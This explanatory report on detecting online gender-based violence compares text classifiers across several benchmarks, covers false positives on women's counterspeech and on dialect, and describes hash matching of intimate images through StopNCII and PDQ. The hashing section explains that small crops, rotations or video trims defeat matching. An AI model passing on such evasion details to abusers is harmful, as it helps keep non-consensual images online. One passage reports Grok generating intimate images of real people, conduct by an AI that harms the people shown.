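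Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025), in *Beyond Binary Moderation*, got better results with prompting alone. GPT-4o classified 1,440 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 98% precision and 77% recall. The final prompt included 33 examples. The researchers refined it over 20 rounds by studying the model's mistakes on comments from the same collection, so these scores are probably higher than they would be on new comments. The model was weakest on sexism that depended on context.

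Scores fall quickly as the categories become finer, partly because some categories are rare. The test set for the 11 categories contains only 14 comments of one type and 16 of another. Khan and colleagues achieved the best result in the 11-category column by generating extra training examples for the five rarest categories. A platform that only needs to detect sexist posts can ignore this problem, but one that reviews threats before insults needs accurate categories.

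### How Meedan's team built ALTO

Far less evidence exists for most other languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 27 safety tests for language models and related tools, only seven of which focused on languages with few digital resources. Zhang and colleagues searched 140 datasets for material on gendered abuse in Arabic, French or Swahili and found four they could use, only one of which covered Swahili.

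Their own dataset, ALTO, contains 954 posts in Levantine Arabic, 1,026 in African French and 1,042 in Swahili. Local organisations ran tip lines on WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook Messenger, where people could forward abuse they had come across. People in some regions sent much less than those in others, so the team also searched X for words the organisations had suggested. Together the two methods produced a pool of about 19,000 posts.

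Annotators then labelled roughly 1,000 posts per language, in rounds that favoured the posts that were hardest for the current model to classify. This uses annotators' time well, but it means ALTO can't show how common each kind of abuse is. The annotators settled on harassment or hate speech for 898 posts, doxxing for 87 and threats for 68. All the doxxing was in Swahili.

For the tests, Zhang and colleagues reduced the labels to whether or not a post was online gender-based violence. About 43% of the 2,117 posts they used were abusive. They compared three kinds of existing system. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, in a smaller and a larger version, with a written policy that included definitions and examples. They also tested Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is and doesn't support Swahili, and Learning from the Worst, an English hate-speech classifier that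 they ran on machine translations of the posts.

The team also fine-tuned its own models on ALTO and on part of the older datasets, with one model for each language and one for all three together. To avoid testing a model on posts it had trained on, the researchers divided ALTO into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every part.

### Recall before and after fine-tuning

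Each cell gives precision first and recall second.

| | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 89% / 62% | 63% / 68% | 76% / 39% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 83% / 64% | 63% / 73% | 60% / 43% |
| Perspective | 75% / 69% | 56% / 75% | – |
| Learning from the Worst | 71% / 67% | 60% / 64% | 55% / 47% |
| Fine-tuned, one language | 84% / 80% | 70% / 79% | 60% / 78% |
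| Fine-tuned, all three languages | 69% / 84% | 58% / 88% | 57% / 82% |

In Swahili, the best existing system found 47% of the abuse (113 of about 241 abusive posts), while the model fine-tuned on all three languages found 82% (197 posts). The fine-tuned model also wrongly flagged more harmless posts, 147 compared with 94. The models fine-tuned on a single language found slightly less abuse than the three-language model but had better precision. They also had a higher F1 than every existing system in all three languages, and the differences were statistically significant.

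Using a larger model did not help much. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard had better precision than the smaller one, but it missed more abuse in every language. At least on this test, a few hundred local examples made more difference than model size.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the fine-tuned models learning ALTO's definition rather than its languages. Perspective measures toxicity, and the translated classifier detects hate speech of any kind, so either could disagree with ALTO's labels and still be correct by its own definition. The comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard is fairer because that model was given ALTO's definition. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because their training posts came from the same searches as the test posts and were labelled by the same annotators. It is not known how well they would classify other text, such as Swahili comments from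 TikTok.

### The abuse that classifiers missed

Existing systems missed covert abuse more consistently than any other type. ALTO's annotators used a separate label, "animosity", for stereotypes, condescending advice and backhanded compliments. One French example advises men to talk to women only when they are ovulating. The table compares the share of posts that the systems missed.

| | Posts | Existing systems | Fine-tuned, one language | Fine-tuned, all three |
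|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert abuse, Arabic | 32 | 50–66% | 47% | 22% |
| Covert abuse, French | 91 | 40–48% | 30% | 18% |
| Covert abuse, Swahili | 21 | 33–62% | 14% | 0% |
| Open insults, Arabic | 103 | 26–38% | 14% | 11% |
| Open insults, French | 38 | 21–53% | 32% | 16% |
| Open insults, Swahili | 120 | 44–56% | 20% | 15% |
| Objectification, Swahili | 20 | 65–80% | 45% | 40% |
| Doxxing, Swahili | 13 | 62–77% | 46% | 31% |
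| Threats of violence, French | 17 | 12–24% | 35% | 18% |

Swahili is a partial exception, because the systems missed objectification and doxxing even more often than covert abuse. Translation explains some of these misses. The English classifier missed 16 of the 20 objectifying posts. When annotators checked 20 translations per language, they found that recent slang and covert meanings were often lost. For example, a phrase that reduces a woman to a used object can be translated as an odd but harmless sentence.

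Fine-tuning helped with covert abuse because the models had seen local examples of it, but the French single-language model missed six of the 17 threats of violence, while Perspective missed only two. With so few posts, this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the French model would be the worse choice on a platform where threats matter most. Choosing between these systems would require a much larger test of threats than ALTO provides.

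### Why precision falls when abuse is rare

Precision depends on the base rate, and ALTO and most other tests contain far more abuse than a real platform, where usually fewer than one post in a hundred is abusive:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Take a classifier that finds 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and run it on 10,000 posts. If 43% of them are abusive, as in ALTO, its precision is excellent. If 1% are, most of what it flags is harmless:

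| | 43% abusive | 1% abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 4,300 | 100 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 3,440 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 285 | 495 |
| Precision | 92% | 14% |

A platform that deleted everything this classifier flagged would delete six harmless posts for every abusive one. If 1% of posts are abusive, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.07%, or one harmless post in 1,500, to keep precision at 92%.

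The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues ran the existing systems on French posts from the older datasets, only 2.9% of which were abusive. Perspective's recall was 77%, close to its 75% on ALTO's French data, but its precision dropped from 56% to 4%. It found 20 of the 26 abusive posts and wrongly flagged about 467 others. If 45% of the posts had been abusive, as in ALTO's French data, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 54%, so nearly all of the drop was due to the base rate. The researchers had set a low threshold, which made the number of false positives especially high.

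Even a very precise classifier becomes less precise when abuse is rare. Dev and colleagues' version of GPT-4o wrongly flagged about six of 1,000 harmless GitHub comments. At that error rate, its precision would fall from 98% to about 56% if 1% of comments were sexist. Six mistakes are also too few to estimate the error rate well. In addition, most GitHub comments are about code, which is harder to mistake for abuse than political arguments are.

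### HateDay: testing on ordinary tweets

Researchers can avoid these corrections by testing classifiers on a random sample. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws 240,000 tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

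The team measured performance by average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. A model ranks the tweets from highest to lowest score. The researchers then calculate the precision at each point where a hateful tweet appears and average the results. If three hateful tweets came first, fourth and tenth in a list of ten, the precisions would be 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision would be 60%.

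| Test data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written for the purpose | 87.2% |
| Academic hate-speech datasets | 40% |
| HateDay's random tweets | 9.4% |

Zhang and colleagues cite the last two figures as plain precision, but 9.4% isn't the share of flagged tweets that were hateful, because that share depends on the threshold. The figure does mean that many of the highest-ranked tweets were harmless. No threshold could give both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

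Average precision, like precision, falls with the base rate, so the drop from 40% to 9.4% doesn't mean that the models became four times worse. A model that ranked HateDay tweets at random would score about 0.7%, so the models were much better than guessing. They were still far from good enough to delete tweets without a person checking.

The models scored low partly because hate speech was rare, but also because they confused it with offensive language. Nearly a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, such as a user telling someone to stop talking rubbish. Swearing and insults look similar to hate speech, and in these samples they were between 2.5 and 19 times as common. The models also had trouble with the kinds of hate that academic datasets neglect. Gender-based hate was over-represented among missed tweets in seven of the 12 samples, and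 political hate in ten. Models performed better when their training data covered the same targets as real hate, but more training data made no clear difference.

HateDay covers all hate speech rather than online gender-based violence, and the number of hateful tweets per sample ranges from 31 to 430, so the figures for some countries are rough. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available models from 2024, and their two general-purpose language models were small. A platform's own classifiers can use information that outsiders don't have, such as a user's history and previous reports. Newer systems may do considerably better on the same tweets, but the low base rate of hate speech would limit their precision too.

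### Having people review the highest scores

A platform can send the posts a classifier scores highest to human reviewers instead of deleting them. The main question is then how many posts the reviewers have to read.

In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured how well classifiers find hateful tweets in Nigeria. They adapted a language model to Nigerian English, Pidgin and other local usage with 2.2 billion tweets, then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 labelled ones. They tested it on a random sample of 30,000 tweets, of which only 0.16% were hateful. Its average precision was 34%, compared with 4% for Perspective and 3% for GPT-3.5.

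| Share of tweets that people review | Tweets to review per day | Share of hateful tweets found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 60% |
| 10% | 92,000 | 76% |

A small team could read 9,200 tweets a day, and about one in ten would be hateful. The next 82,800 tweets would contain only about 240 more hateful ones, or one in every 350, and a quarter of the hate would still be online.

These estimates are uncertain because the random sample contained just 49 hateful tweets. The true share of hateful tweets that reviewers would find in the top 1% could plausibly be between 46 and 74%. Results may also be better for Nigeria than elsewhere because the researchers built a model for it. With the best public models in HateDay, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would catch only 20 to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

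To catch more than 80% of abusive tweets, people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. In 2022, that was 5.1 million tweets a day in English. If one person could review 1,000 a day, the platform would need 5,100 people reading some of the worst material on the site every day for English alone.

Human review is therefore affordable for small communities or for the most serious abuse, but it can't find most hate on a large platform at a reasonable cost. It also does little to catch covert abuse, because reviewers never see a condescending proverb that the classifier gives a low score.

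### Passing on only the uncertain posts

Another approach is selective prediction, in which the system labels a post as abusive or not abusive only when its confidence is high, and people review the rest. Reviewers then see doubtful posts instead of obvious threats.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 692 English and Spanish posts from EXIST 2023, each with labels from six annotators. Their version of GPT-4o was right about 82.8% of all the posts. They then let it decide only half of them, and compared several ways of choosing which half:

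| Model and basis for choosing the posts | Accuracy on the chosen half |
|---|---|
| Their model, mainly by how far annotators had agreed | 96.2% |
| Their model, mainly by agreement predicted from the text | 88.7% |
| Their model, by its own confidence | 87.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned GPT-4o, by its own confidence | 95.1% |

A platform couldn't get the 96.2% result in practice, because several people would first have to label every post, which is the work it wants to avoid. Predicting annotators' agreement from the text helped much less because the predictions were poor. The most useful result is that an ordinary fine-tuned model did almost as well using its own confidence scores, without any information from annotators.

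That model made about 123 mistakes on all 692 posts. If it had classified only the 346 it was most confident about, it would have made 17. The other 346 contained the remaining 106, so they were the right ones to pass on. Selective prediction also made two much smaller models more accurate on the 4,000 test comments in EDOS.

However, accuracy can be misleading here, because many of the posts that are easy to decide are plainly harmless. When Wang and colleagues used the annotators' actual agreement to choose which posts people should judge, the system passed on roughly 60% of the sexist posts but none of the 143 that annotators had not placed in any category of sexism. People would still have to judge most of the sexist posts, and they would often disagree, since these are largely the posts on which the annotators had split.

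A large platform can't send half of its posts to reviewers. It might not need to, because a much larger share of ordinary posts is obviously harmless than in EXIST. But this test doesn't show how many posts would still need review, or how precise the automatic decisions would be when only one post in a hundred is abusive. Finding out would take a trial on a random sample like HateDay's.

Alajmi and Pergola replaced the human reviewers with a large language model that plays several characters, including a linguist, a lawyer, a psychologist and a woman who has experienced sexism. The characters comment on each uncertain post and respond to one another, and then a separate model classifies the post. This raised the macro-F1 on EDOS from 0.899 to 0.921. For the 89 comments that contained threats or encouraged harm, the F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.86.

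The panel did worse where the right answer depended on a fine distinction in the annotators' guidelines. In one category, annotators had to separate comments that blame a victim from neutral remarks about risk. The fine-tuned model's F1 there was 0.41, and the panel lowered it to 0.19. The category had only 21 comments, but the result is plausible because the fine-tuned model had learned from the annotators' decisions, while the characters argued from general knowledge. Human reviewers who don't know the guidelines would probably make similar mistakes.

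## Legitimate speech that classifiers flag by mistake

A false-positive rate is an average over all harmless posts, and most of those look nothing like abuse. Classifiers make mistakes far more often on the harmless posts that do resemble it. Women write many of these themselves, because describing or answering abuse usually means repeating some of its words. These invented examples show six common kinds:

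| Kind of speech | Example | What resembles abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting a threat | "He wrote: 'I know where you live and I'm coming tonight.' I've told the police." | The whole threat is there |
| Counterspeech, which answers or condemns abuse | "Stop telling women to get back in the kitchen." | The insult it objects to |
| Reclaimed slur, which a group uses for itself | "Birthday dinner with my bitches" | The slur |
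| Minority dialect | "That girl a savage, she killed them tonight," about a basketball player | Violent words used as praise |
| Sexual-health information | "See a doctor if you notice any discharge from a nipple." | Words for intimate parts of the body |
| Discussion of gender roles | "Should a mother go back to work before her child starts school?" | The subject itself |

### HateCheck's paired sentences

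An ordinary test set may contain only a handful of the legitimate posts that classifiers are likely to flag, so Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote their own test, *HateCheck*. They first interviewed 21 people from organisations that work on online hate, several of whom complained that moderation systems catch people who quote hate to condemn it. The test has 3,728 short English sentences, and each harmless one is a slightly altered version of a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will give both the same label and get one wrong.

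The results from 2020 show how badly classifiers used to do on this kind of speech. The research models in the table are two versions of BERT, an early language model, and SiftNinja was a commercial filter.

| | Research models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged: quotes hate to condemn it | 67–73% | 84% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged: reclaimed slurs | 60–67% | 72% | 81% |
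| Wrongly flagged: denies a hateful claim ("No woman deserves to die") | 87–88% | 96% | 4% |
| Missed: plain statements of hatred | 9–11% | 1% | 92% |

SiftNinja seems much better than the others at handling quotations, but it flagged little besides slurs. Its low false-positive rate is no achievement, because it missed 92% of plain hatred.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, repeated the test in September 2026 with four current language models from Chinese providers. All four scored between 95% and 97% on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that a model classifies correctly. Quotation still caused errors in one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it (16%, compared with 84% for Perspective six years earlier). In its explanations, the model often recognized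 the hateful phrase as a quotation but still counted it against the post.

The improvement is large, but probably smaller in practice than the scores suggest. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen its sentences during training. The sentences are also easy in some ways. They average nine words, and the researchers left out humour and anything that needs context because they wanted only cases with a clear answer.

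MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of all its mistakes, so human reviewers who saw only low-confidence posts would miss most of them. Confidence scores from two of the other models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek Flash, separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

Wang and Song also compared identical sentences about different groups, which removed most of the differences in false positives. Those differences had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. But two models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected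 characteristic, did not clearly narrow the gap.

### Women who report abuse

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "feminism divides society" is using that claim, while someone who replies "only people who have never read a feminist believe that feminism divides society" is mentioning it to reject it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could distinguish use from mention in replies that experts had written to hateful statements. GPT-4 wrongly classified 8.9% of the replies as hateful, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%.

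GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies to hate and misinformation more often when it confused mentioning harmful language, for example by quoting it, with using it. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it made this mistake and 4.5% of the rest. Explaining the difference between mention and use in the prompt reduced the errors.

Perspective wrongly flagged 84% of quotations in HateCheck but only 20% of these replies. The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that HateCheck's sentences repeat more of the abuse. They quote a complete hateful statement, whereas the longest phrase a reply shared with the original statement averaged between three and four words. A post in which a woman copies out a whole threat is more like HateCheck's sentences, so the 20% rate may understate how often such posts are wrongly flagged.

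Some classifiers flag reports of sexism because such reports are labelled as sexist in their training data. Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *He said “who’s gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?”*, argued that a report of a sexist act is not itself sexist. A woman might hear a question like the one in the title before a research conference, and later repeat it online to complain about it. The team built what it describes as the first French dataset labelled for sexism detection, and separated messages that are really sexist from women's accounts of sexism they have experienced.

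EXIST, a long-running series of shared tasks on sexism, similarly distinguishes between direct sexism, reports of sexism, and messages that condemn it (*FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, 2025). In one example of a report, a teacher describes a pupil who couldn't believe he had lost a race to a girl. However, EXIST's yes-or-no task labels all three categories as sexist. A classifier with a perfect score would therefore flag the teacher's message, and EXIST's headline scores don't measure whether a system avoids flagging women who report sexism.

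*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) labels both counterspeech and reported sexism in social media videos as non-sexist. Chiril and colleagues' dataset instead counts counterspeech among the positive examples, so Zhang and colleagues, who built the ALTO dataset with Meedan, left it out of their tests. A platform that trains on someone else's labels therefore needs to check which rule the annotators followed. If it gets this wrong, the classifier will learn to flag victims, and the error won't show up in the usual test scores.

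### Reclaimed slurs and dialect

Mistakes are harder to define when slurs have been reclaimed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked women, Black people and LGBTQIA+ people to judge posts containing a slur against their own group, with 100 posts for each slur. Agreement was low for every slur, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for "bitch", 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. The study had only 21 annotators, recruited through networks for AI researchers, and their lack of training probably lowered agreement. Even so, the results make it hard to claim that a community has a single view that a classifier could learn.

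Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then ran the same 300 posts through Perspective and eight systems based on language models, four general-purpose and four built for moderation. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post. It was designed to check conversations between people and chatbots, so it may be a poor choice for social media. But a platform that used it there would remove all of this speech. Agreement with the annotators' majority vote, corrected for chance, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 across the systems. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word.

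Those scores make the models look worse than they should. If annotators barely agree about the n-word, their majority vote depends partly on who happened to take part, and no system could match it closely. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were also fairly old.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse. The largest gain was for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, whose F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the new instruction lowered the scores it gave to both kinds of post, by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This has much the same effect as raising the threshold for flagging posts, which leaves up more reclaimed slurs but also more abuse. A better prompt also can't supply context that is missing from the text. "Birthday dinner with my bitches" reads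 differently if a woman posts it about her friends than if a man posts it about his employees, and a classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two.

The poor results for the n-word fit earlier studies, noted by Wang and Song, which found that classifiers over-flag African American English. In one of the best known, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. The problem began with the labels, and annotators called fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was in.

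Drag performers face a related problem because they often use mock insults to show affection. In 2021, Thiago Dias Oliva, Dennys Antonialli and Alessandra Gomes used Perspective to score the tweets of well-known American drag queens. Some of the drag queens had higher average toxicity scores than prominent white nationalists, who tend to express hateful ideas in polite language. Scoring words rather than meaning therefore penalises friendly insults and misses politely worded hatred.

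Both studies predate current language models, and HateCheck can't update their findings because none of its 29 tests covers dialect. ALTO includes a recent example in African French. A woman writes that a man took her for a "go facile", slang for a promiscuous woman, and that he shot himself in the foot. The models fine-tuned on ALTO flagged her post, although she was reporting the insult and turning it against the man.

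### Harmless posts about women

The harmless posts in ALTO fall into two groups: those about women or gender minorities, and those about anything else. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each system wrongly flagged posts in each group. Each cell gives the rate for posts about women or gender minorities, followed by the rate for the other posts.

| | Levantine Arabic | African French | Swahili |
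|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 12% / 2% | 54% / 3% | 19% / 4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 18% / 5% | 59% / 5% | 40% / 11% |
| Perspective | 17% / 19% | 60% / 29% | – |
| Learning from the Worst | 21% / 23% | 46% / 17% | 33% / 21% |
| Fine-tuned, one language | 23% / 4% | 45% / 6% | 66% / 22% |
| Fine-tuned, all three languages | 59% / 10% | 79% / 14% | 75% / 26% |

Existing systems flagged between 12% and 60% of harmless posts that mention gender, compared with 2% to 29% of harmless posts that don't. The gap was widest in French. In Arabic, Perspective and Learning from the Worst each flagged the two groups at about the same rate.

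Fine-tuning helped models find more of the abuse but usually made this problem worse. The French single-language model is the exception, with a rate of 45%, slightly below that of every existing system. The three-language model found about 35 more abusive French posts than the single-language one, but wrongly flagged about 95 more harmless posts that mention gender. This trade-off could be acceptable for a team that reviews every flagged post, but a platform that deletes flagged posts automatically would remove nearly three more harmless posts for each extra abusive one.

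Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on many languages lose some of the nuance of each. The mix of posts in ALTO may also contribute to false positives. Among the test posts that mention gender, roughly 73% are abusive in Swahili, 65% in Arabic and 59% in French, while other posts are almost never abusive, because the definition requires a link to gender. A model can therefore score well by treating any mention of women as a sign of abuse. Single-language fine-tuning added the most false positives in Swahili, where this shortcut works best, and none in French, where it works least well. Three languages are too few to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, adding more harmless posts about women to the training data should reduce these errors.

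These rates are probably higher than they would be on a real platform, because the team chose posts in a way that left few easy ones in ALTO. But abuse is usually so rare on a platform that a classifier with even a tenth of the highest rate in the table would flag several harmless posts about women for every abusive one.

### Religious advice and debate about gender roles

On MuDAS, a dataset of Arabic YouTube comments, two classifiers with similar scores made opposite mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted with the annotators' definition of sexism, with two smaller Arabic models they had fine-tuned. GPT-5.6 Terra had an average macro-F1 of 0.80, and the better small model had 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra called too many comments sexist, wrongly flagging about 206 of the roughly 776 comments (27%) that most annotators considered harmless.

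The researchers read the comments that only one kind of model had got wrong:

| GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged | Comments | The small models missed | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or modesty advice | 35 | Sexist generalisations in longer comments | 21 |
| Neutral debate on roles, money or law | 22 | Gender roles presented as duty or praise | 20 |
| Attacks on one specific woman | 12 | Victim-blaming | 9 |
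| Other | 20 | Other | 23 |
| Total | 89 | Total | 73 |

GPT-5.6 Terra flagged a comment whose writer tells a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women rather than a choice. It also flagged one whose writer asks when a wife who works hard and studies will have time for her husband, and says that someone has to help at home. All three annotators considered both comments harmless. The small models missed a comment that two of the three annotators had called sexist, in which the writer defines a wife's duty as obedience and bringing up children.

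A platform relying on GPT-5.6 Terra would risk removing religious discussion, much of it possibly between women, while one relying on the small models would leave up sexism that contains no insults.

Part of the over-flagging came from the definition. When Bazaid and Zubiaga replaced the annotators' definition with a gender-neutral one, the average number of false positives rose from 206 to 238. Many of the extra false positives were criticism of men. Using the annotators' definition removed nearly all of those, but the model still flagged advice about modesty.

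It is debatable how many of these flags are mistakes. Telling women how to dress can be sincere religious advice or a way of controlling them, and the annotators labeled some comments that policed women's modesty as sexist. However, all three annotators called 23 of the 35 flagged pieces of religious or modesty advice harmless, so most of these errors don't depend on one person's vote. Only one researcher sorted the comments into categories, and only comments that a model had got wrong. The counts therefore show which kinds of speech models misclassified, but not what share of all religious advice GPT-5.6 Terra would flag.

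### Pictures of women's bodies

Image classifiers have a similar bias. In 2023, the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon for the Guardian. The tools tended to rate photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men, for example when both were in underwear or exercising. They also rated a medical picture of a breast examination as sexual or explicit. If a cancer charity posted such a picture, a platform that relies on tools like these could remove it or show it to fewer people. The companies may well have improved their products since then.

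Tools that are strict about nudity can still miss violence against women. *What counts as harm* (2026) tested commercial image-moderation tools on 100 thumbnails from pornographic videos and found that they flagged guns as violent but missed acts such as strangulation. A platform that uses such tools could therefore hide a breast examination but miss a man choking a woman.

There is less evidence about mistakes on text about sexual health. HateCheck has no test for it, and neither ALTO nor MuDAS reports it as a separate category. A classifier that reacts to words for intimate parts of the body would presumably flag some of this text by mistake too, but how often is unknown.

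### Why test errors are not removals

None of these tests can show how many real posts platforms have removed. Researchers wrote HateCheck's sentences, and they chose the posts in ALTO and MuDAS partly because those posts were likely to contain abuse or be hard to classify. The classifiers they tested may not be the ones platforms use.

Suppose women on a platform post 10,000 copies of threats in a month, and its classifier wrongly flags 16% of them, as MiniMax did with HateCheck's quotations. If the platform deletes everything it flags, 1,600 of these posts disappear. If it deletes only posts that score above 0.95 and sends the other flagged posts to careful reviewers, perhaps 200 disappear, and some of those return after an appeal. The classifier's error rate is the same in both cases, and outsiders usually know neither the threshold nor how many such posts women write.

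## Detecting and removing intimate images, real and AI-made

A text classifier can detect a threat from its wording, but an intimate image often contains no sign of what makes it abusive. If a woman sells a nude photo to her subscribers and a former partner later posts it to humiliate her, the two files can be identical. The second is a non-consensual intimate image only because she didn't agree to the post, and no classifier can detect that from the image.

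A platform that bans all nudity can delete every copy of an intimate image without checking whether the person shown consented to its being posted. X allows consensual adult nudity, so it has to distinguish copies posted with consent from those posted without it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that this problem doesn't arise with sexual images of children, because those are never acceptable and a platform can remove any it recognises.

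Consent is just as hard to establish when AI made the image. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, identified 1,526 public conversations on X in which a user asked the chatbot Grok for an intimate image of a real person and got one. The user claimed to be the person pictured in 57 of them and referred to someone else in the other 1,469. Most of those 1,469 requests were probably made without the pictured person's consent. But a man could ask for a picture of his girlfriend with her agreement, and someone who writes "me" could be lying. The team's annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether a picture showed a real person.

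Platforms depend heavily on the person in the picture to tell them that she didn't consent. She can report each post as she finds it, or she can register the image once so that platforms can use hash matching to look for copies.

### From a phone to a shared list

The best-known register is StopNCII, which Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL. Suppose a woman's former boyfriend threatens to post a nude photo of her. According to StopNCII's *FAQ* and its guide *How StopNCII.org Works*, this is what happens:

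1. She selects the photo on her own phone, which computes a fingerprint, or hash. Only the hash leaves the phone.
2. StopNCII adds the hash to its list and gives her a case number and PIN, which she needs to check on the case or withdraw it.
3. Participating platforms receive the hash and compare it with the hashes of images that people upload.
4. If the boyfriend uploads the photo and the two hashes are close enough, the platform checks the picture against its rules and can remove it.

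The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that people have used the service to protect two million images.

For photos, StopNCII uses PhotoDNA, a Microsoft algorithm, and PDQ, which Facebook released publicly in 2019. According to the documentation for one version on the software site pkg.go.dev, PDQ first shrinks the picture and converts it to greyscale. It then smooths the picture down to 64 by 64 points and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. PDQ keeps 256 numbers for the coarse patterns and discards the fine detail. Numbers above the median become 1s and the rest become 0s, giving a 256-bit hash.

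Software compares two hashes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions where they differ. For example, the distance between 10110010 and 10010011 is 2. Two copies of the same picture should have a distance at or near 0, while unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 positions. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that PDQ's makers suggest treating a distance of 30 or less as a match, while the documentation on pkg.go.dev gives 31.

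If every bit were random, the distances between unrelated pictures would have a standard deviation of 8. A distance of 30 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average, so false matches would practically never happen. Real pictures are less varied. Passport photos, for instance, all show a head and shoulders against a flat background, and two nude photos in the same pose may also share much of their pattern. Raising the permitted distance therefore catches more true matches but also produces more false ones.

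Videos are easier to disguise because StopNCII hashes them with MD5, which matches only exact copies of a file. Trimming a second from the end is enough to avoid a match. The service advises people to register screenshots of a video as well.

### What hash matching misses

Dalins and colleagues, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from child abuse investigations. They altered each image in several ways and measured how much its hash changed.

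| Change to the image | Result with a maximum distance of 30 |
|---|---|
| Saved in another format | 99.96% still matched |
| Short text added in a corner | The vast majority still matched |
| Shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side | Nearly all still matched |
| Shrunk to 64 pixels | Most still matched, but many did not |
| Large opaque logo added in a corner | Just over half no longer matched |
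| Cropped | Matching failed after a loss of less than 5% of the image |
| Rotated | Matching fell away sharply beyond about 5 degrees |

PDQ works well on pictures that have been saved and reposted, but badly on cropped ones, because cropping moves everything in the picture relative to its frame. Even when software computed extra hashes to allow for such changes, the closest hash of a cropped image was about 57 away from the original's on average, so a platform would have to permit a distance of nearly 60 and accept many more false matches. Platforms may use other tools alongside PDQ, but someone who knows how matching works can probably get a picture past PDQ in a few seconds.

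Many images never reach StopNCII's list of hashes, because the service accepts a hash only from the person in the image, and she needs a copy to make one. She can't register a photo that someone took secretly, or a fake in a group chat she has never seen.

A woman can register a fake with StopNCII if she has a copy of it. David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, points out in an announcement by Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, that this can block the fake before anyone shares it. But the hash covers only that fake. If the man who made it used a holiday photo, he can put the photo through a nudification tool again and get a different body in a different pose, which won't match. She can't prevent this by registering the holiday photo, because StopNCII takes only intimate images. Hash matching therefore works much better for a leaked photograph, which has one original, than for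 AI-made images.

StopNCII also works only on platforms that take part. It doesn't cover encrypted messages, and much of the abuse is on obscure websites. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, studied copyright complaints about intimate images and found that the most frequently reported websites were small. Across web hosts, only 4% of the reported addresses came down within 48 hours.

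Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has expected many services with a high risk of intimate image abuse to use hash matching or something equally effective. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adding StopNCII, and several had blocked visitors from Britain instead. These blocks stop people in Britain from seeing a woman's photo, unless they use software that hides their location, but the photo stays online for everyone else.

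### Wrong and malicious entries

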